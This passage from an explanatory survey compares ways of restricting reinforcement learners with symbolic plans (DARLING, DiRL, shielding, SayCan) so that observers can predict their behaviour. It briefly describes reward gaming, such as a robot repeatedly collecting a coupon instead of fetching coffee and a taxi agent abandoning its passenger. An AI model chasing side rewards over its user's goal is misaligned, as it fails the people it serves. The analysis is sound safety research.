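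2. The program discards redundant plans. A plan is redundant if one can cut out an unbroken run of actions and still reach the goal. The program merges the remaining plans into a list of allowed actions for each state.
3. The agent learns from reward which of the allowed actions to take.

One test of DARLING used a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal ten squares north of the start and a door on the way. The full task has 1,526 combinations of square and action. DARLING's list contained 106 of them, spread over 53 squares, and an observer could print it before the agent had learned anything.

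The agent could still adapt. The door was always closed at first and became more likely to be open over 600 episodes, so the best route changed from a detour around a wall to the direct route north through the door. DARLING soon learned the detour and switched to the door around episode 400. An ordinary learner without a plan had still not switched when the experiment ended after 800 episodes. It also had to explore the whole grid, and averaged about −2,250 points over the first five episodes, compared with about −100 for DARLING.

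Leonetti and colleagues guarantee that the agent can learn the best policy that uses only allowed actions, which may be worse than the best policy overall. The guarantee assumes that any action the model permits is possible in the real world. The model can be completely wrong about the penalty for each action, because the planner uses only the number of steps.

The list of allowed actions grows when an action has an unexpected result that leaves the agent in a state with no allowed actions. The planner then makes new plans from that state and adds their actions to the list, so an older printout would be incomplete. Nothing else, including a high reward, can extend the list, and the goal stays the same.

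### What the filter throws away

In the earlier taxi example, the direct route has nine actions, so DARLING's limit is 13.5, and the 13-action detour through the bonus square is short enough. If the detour never crosses its own path, no run of actions can be cut out of it, so the filter would keep it and the taxi could learn that the bonus is worth the extra driving.

Suppose instead that the bonus square is at the end of a dead-end street, so the taxi has to drive in and come back out the same way. The plan would still deliver the passenger without this side trip, so the plan is redundant, and DARLING discards it however large the bonus is.

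The same rule removes plans with extra laps for a returning coupon, which PEORL's quality bound would have encouraged. But it does not rule out all laps, because the program merges the plans it accepts. If one plan goes north along a street and another goes south, both moves are allowed, and a learner could drive back and forth. Leonetti and colleagues do not discuss this consequence of the merging rule. Their agents had no reason to drive back and forth, since every action in the experiments had a cost.

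Like a quantilizer, DARLING restricts the agent to a set of reasonable behaviours. It defines "reasonable" by the length of the plan, whereas a quantilizer defines it by how people usually act. Plan length is easier to calculate, but a short plan can still be harmful.

### Two weeks in an office building

DARLING also ran on a BWIBot, the kind of robot that later appeared in the TMP-RL video. Leonetti and colleagues published times from the real robot, which worked on three tasks, three to five hours a day for about two weeks. DARLING controlled it for ten days and a plain planner for three days. The robot stopped any attempt that reached 15 minutes.

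In one task, the robot had to find a person called personA. The plain planner always started by asking people in the laboratory, whether or not they were willing to answer, and took just under ten minutes on average. DARLING learned within about 40 attempts to go straight to personA's office, which took about two minutes.

PersonB was harder to find because he was often out or had his door closed. The plain planner failed in most attempts. By its 60th attempt, DARLING had settled on going to personA's office and asking him where personB was, which took about as long as finding personA.

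These results are good evidence that a robot can learn useful habits without sending values back to the planner. They also show that a fixed set of plans does not determine how often the robot uses each one. A reader of the accepted plans would have known that the robot might ask personA about personB, but not that it would do so regularly. The robot was learning only to save time, so it did not account for the interruptions to personA. The students in the laboratory were eager to help at first but soon began to ignore the robot.

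The designer did not fully control which plans were accepted either. To keep the robot responsive, the program stopped planning after ten seconds. Leonetti and colleagues acknowledge that with such a deadline, the agent has no control over which plans make the list. A faster computer could therefore find more plans in the same time and give the same robot more options.

### Choosing the order of the steps

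*Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) restricts the learner more tightly. The planner produces a partial-order plan, which lists the actions but fixes their order only where it matters. To deliver coffee and mail, for example, a robot must get each item before delivering it, so the four actions can come in six orders. The learner picks the order that suits the robot's position, but it can choose only options that advance the plan.

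*Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper by the same group, directly tested whether this restriction helps. Several learners started with the same practised skills and earned a reward for completing a plan. The learner that could choose only options that advanced the plan did best. The unrestricted learners needed up to ten times as much practice just to match a program that followed one fixed plan.

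The 2020 paper shows what the restriction can cost. In the last of four office tasks, the three programs compared as follows:

| Program | Training steps | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| options restricted by a partial-order plan | 70,000 | about 10 steps longer than the best route |
| unrestricted options | 1,800,000 | about the same, and later about 5 steps longer than the best route |
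| ordinary Q-learning | 3,850,000 | the best route |

Illanes and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a plan reaches the goal with certainty if a plan exists and the action model is accurate. Accuracy is a strong condition here, because every perfectly learned option must always finish and change exactly what the model lists. The rewards must also either give every action a penalty, with no discount for later penalties, or reward only reaching the goal.

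Other rewards can undermine the goal even when the plan stays the same. Illanes and colleagues warn that an agent might collect positive rewards instead of doing what the user asked. In their system, this could happen inside an option, because each option learns from the environment's reward plus any bonus for finishing. Suppose a coupon reappears near the coffee machine and later rewards count in full. The robot can earn more by collecting the coupon repeatedly than by completing "get coffee", so the plan never advances. The planner cannot prevent this because it happens within a single step of the plan.

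Penalties can also keep an agent from pursuing the goal if later ones are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 1 point per step forever adds up to only 10 points. If the way to the goal starts with a 20-point penalty, the agent does better by staying where it is.

The second test environment, a crafting game based on *Minecraft*, did not meet the accuracy condition. If the agent carried wood across a tool bench, the wood turned into a plank, even when the agent needed it as wood. The learner with the partial-order plan did no better than the one with unrestricted options. The partial-order learner improved considerably when the program checked after each option which parts of the plan were still valid, but still did not find very good solutions.

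### Leaving every choice to the planner

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models*, by Lee, Katz and colleagues at IBM (2022), the planner, rather than the learner, chooses every option. The program turns each action in the planning model into an option that starts where the action's preconditions hold and ends where its effects hold. Whenever an option ends, the planner makes a new plan from the current state and starts the first option in it. The learner only practises the moves within each option.

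The program also discourages side effects. An action in a planning model leaves most facts unchanged, and the learner loses points if its moves change any of them. If "go to the kitchen" should leave the vase intact, the learner loses points for breaking the vase on the way.

The penalty discourages the learner from changing a fact but does not prevent it. Lee and colleagues say that one cannot restrict what happens in the learner's environment, so they can only hope that the penalty steers the learner towards the intended behaviour. Under their formula, the penalty applies at every step while the fact remains changed. With a penalty of 5 points per step, the learner would lose about 50 points for breaking the vase ten steps before the end of the option, but about 5 for breaking it at the last moment. It receives no penalty for changing something the planning model does not include, such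 as the balls lying in the rooms of one test environment.

In one set of tests, the agent moved through simulated grids with up to nine rooms and usually had to find keys and unlock doors. In the grids with four and nine rooms, only the new method, combined with the PPO learning algorithm, made steady progress. The same planner made hardly any with a different learning algorithm. A fixed plan therefore does not guarantee that the agent will learn the skills it needs.

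This design is the easiest to predict at the level of plans, because an observer with a copy of the planner and the current symbolic state can work out the next option without any learned values. However, experience never improves the plan. In TMP-RL's three-door task, this kind of planner could not learn that the bottom door takes 60 seconds to open, and might choose that door every time.

An earlier version of the work, *AI Planning Annotation in Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Katz and colleagues, 2021), gave the learner more freedom. The program made one plan in advance and trained an option for each action in the plan. The learner could use these options or any single low-level move, in any order. The plan made learning faster by adding choices, but it did not limit what the agent could do.

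### Values that measure only success

A designer can also let the planner use learned values but restrict what those values mean. In DiRL, the method from *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), a value is the probability that a skill succeeds. The user writes the task as a formula, such as "reach room A or room B, then reach room C, and avoid the obstacle throughout". DiRL turns the formula into a map in which each connection is a skill to learn, and looks for the most reliable route through it.

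Suppose a robot can reach room C through A or through B, and its skills succeed at these rates:

| Route | First leg | Second leg | Chance that both succeed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| through B | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

The route through A is better overall, though a program that looked only at the first leg would go to B. To find the better route, DiRL gives each leg a weight of −log(success rate), using natural logarithms. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the route with the lowest total weight is the most reliable, and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, can find it.

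DiRL trains a skill only when the search needs its cost. Here it first trains the legs to A and B, which have costs of 0.11 and 0.05. B has the lower cost, so DiRL next trains the leg from B to C and finds a total of 0.27 for that route. The cost of reaching A is still below 0.27, so it also trains the leg from A to C, finds a total of 0.21 and returns the route through A. If the leg to A had succeeded only 70% of the time, its cost would have been 0.36, and DiRL would have returned the route through B without training the leg from A to C. Even a perfect leg from A to C could not have raised the chance of success through A above 70%.

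Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the chance of completing the task is at least e^(−cost), which is 0.81 for the route through A. The chance can be higher because the robot might happen to satisfy the formula in some other way. The proof uses the true success rates, but the program must estimate them from trials. Random errors would make the route through B look better about 20% of the time with 100 trials per leg, and about 0.3% of the time with 1,000.

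A success rate also depends on where the skill starts. A robot that has learned to leave room A from the middle may fail if it starts in a corner. DiRL therefore trains each leg from the positions where the earlier legs leave the robot. This makes the estimate realistic for the chosen route, but it violates Dijkstra's algorithm's assumption that edge weights are fixed in advance. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe their search as an effective heuristic, so the route it returns may not be the best.

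In a simulated building with 16 rooms, DiRL learned all five test tasks, which increased in length, while none of the competing programs got beyond the second. The practice it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of skills on the map. It also learned to pick up and place a block with a simulated robot arm. DiRL needs a simulator, or something like one, because it has to restart practice from states it has visited before.

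### A score with a ceiling

DiRL still maximizes a score, but the score is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. No leg of a route can have a negative cost, so going around a loop again would never improve the route, and the map has no loops anyway. A coupon that reappears would make no difference, because the score does not include coupons.

DiRL's values are also easier to interpret than SDRL's gain values, which combine how well a skill is performed with how much it is worth. A value of 0.8 means that the skill succeeds four times out of five, and an operator can check this by running it repeatedly.

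However, the formula's safety condition is not a strict limit. Hitting the obstacle counts as a failure, just like getting lost. An 81% chance of success leaves a 19% chance of failure, and the score does not show how many of those failures are collisions. The robot may also hit the obstacle many times during training, because it has to learn to avoid it.

DiRL's score is simple because it ignores everything except the chance of success. If every action always succeeds, as in PEORL's taxi task, the direct route and a long detour both score zero. Nothing in the score steers the program toward the shorter route, or toward a bonus that the formula leaves out. A designer who cares about time would have to include it in the task, for instance by counting a delivery as successful only if it takes no more than 20 moves.

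In a related design that Cyrus Neary and colleagues proposed in 2022, the user sets the required probability of success for the whole task, and the program derives a requirement for each subtask. Suppose a two-leg trip must succeed at least 75% of the time. The program might first require 87% from each leg, since 0.87 × 0.87 is about 0.76. If the learner cannot get the second leg above 80%, the program raises the requirement for the first leg to about 94%, because 0.75 / 0.8 = 0.9375. If the first leg cannot reach 94%, the program must find another route or conclude that its current skills cannot meet the requirement.

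In this design, learning changes the requirements the program sets for each skill, while the user's overall requirement stays fixed. That overall requirement is guaranteed to be met if every skill meets its own requirement from every state in which it may start. The design also defines how much success is enough, so if the required level is 75%, the robot has no incentive to reach 99%.

### Blocking an action before it happens

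A designer who mainly wants to prevent accidents can leave the learner free to pursue reward and block only dangerous actions. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced this method, called shielding, in 2018. The designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, and a program calculates which actions could lead to a violation. The shield then either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

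A shield checks further ahead than the preconditions in an action model. Suppose a robot uses one unit of charge per move and must never run out away from its charger. It is four moves from the charger and has five units left. The preconditions allow it to move further away because the battery is not empty, but it would then be five moves from the charger with four units left. The shield blocks the move because the robot would run out several moves later, before reaching the charger.

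LLM-SOARL penalises an agent after it breaks a rule, whereas a shield blocks the action beforehand, so it works from the start of training. The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If each move on thick carpet uses two units of charge but the model counts only one, a robot four carpeted moves from the charger with four units left is stranded, even though the model classifies it as safe.

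Like LLM-SOARL's rules, a shield of this kind does not protect the goal. It can enforce prohibitions but cannot ensure that the taxi eventually delivers its passenger, so SDRL's taxi would still have left its passenger behind.

In *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026) combine firm physical limits with feedback to the planner. Their example is a robot that cares for a person with impaired health and movement. A symbolic planner chooses tasks such as bringing medication. Below it, model predictive control repeatedly calculates the robot's next movements from a physical model. Rewards update the planner's costs, much as in Q-learning, but the person can refuse or stop any activity.

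Kungurtsev and colleagues argue that learning can make accidents much rarer but cannot fully guarantee safety, which requires a separate method such as physical modelling. Yet their robot has to learn part of its physical model while working, because its drive has a small gyroscopic effect that nobody has measured precisely. Until the robot has learned this effect, its predictions of its own movements will be slightly wrong, and a designer would have to leave a safety margin around people and furniture. The group tested the system in a simulation with medication and meals, and reports that it adapted to the person's preferences. Although a simulation can show this adaptation, it cannot show whether the physical model is accurate enough for a real home.

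### Filtering a language model's suggestions

SayCan, a robot system that Google researchers presented in 2022, replaced the symbolic planner with a language model. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". For each skill, the language model estimates how useful it would be as the next step in carrying out the user's instruction, and a learned value estimates how likely it is to succeed from the current state. The program multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product, and repeats.

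Suppose a user asks for help with a spilled drink, and no sponge is in sight. The invented numbers below show how the learned value changes the choice:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| go to the table | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The language model alone would have had the robot try to pick up a sponge that wasn't there. The learned value corrects this, but it doesn't measure whether a skill is worthwhile or safe, so reward cannot change the robot's goal. However, the goal is only as reliable as the language model's interpretation of the instruction. If the model gives a high score to a harmful skill that the robot performs well, multiplying the two scores won't exclude it. Unlike PEORL's planner, this method also doesn't check whether the whole sequence reaches a required final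 state.

### The price of a fixed goal

If the designer had made delivery the goal, DARLING and DiRL would have delivered the passenger in all ten of SDRL's taxi tasks. Like PEORL, they would have kept delivering even when it lost reward, until somebody changed the goal.

A program could help with this without setting its own goal. It could keep recording the reward and alert the owner if trips continued to lose points. The owner would then decide whether deliveries had become less important or the meter was broken, which the program cannot determine from the reward. This would be slower than SDRL's automatic switch and would only work if somebody read the alerts.

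Fixed limits also have a drawback, because a planner can only accept plans that its model contains. If a new passage opens in the office and nobody adds it to the model, DARLING will not include it in any plan, and the robot cannot discover it by practising within the accepted plans. An ordinary learner might find it by accident. Leonetti and colleagues reduce the problem by using an optimistic model, which treats a door as open, for example, unless the robot has information that it is closed. This helps with doors that the designer listed, but not with a passage that the designer didn't know about.

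A designer can also raise the limit on plan length so that the filter excludes fewer good plans. The 20-by-20 grid has one plan with 10 actions, none with 11, and 71 with 12, so allowing two extra steps increases the number of plans before filtering from 1 to 72. The agent has a better chance of finding a good route, but it has more to explore, and anyone checking the accepted plans has more to read.
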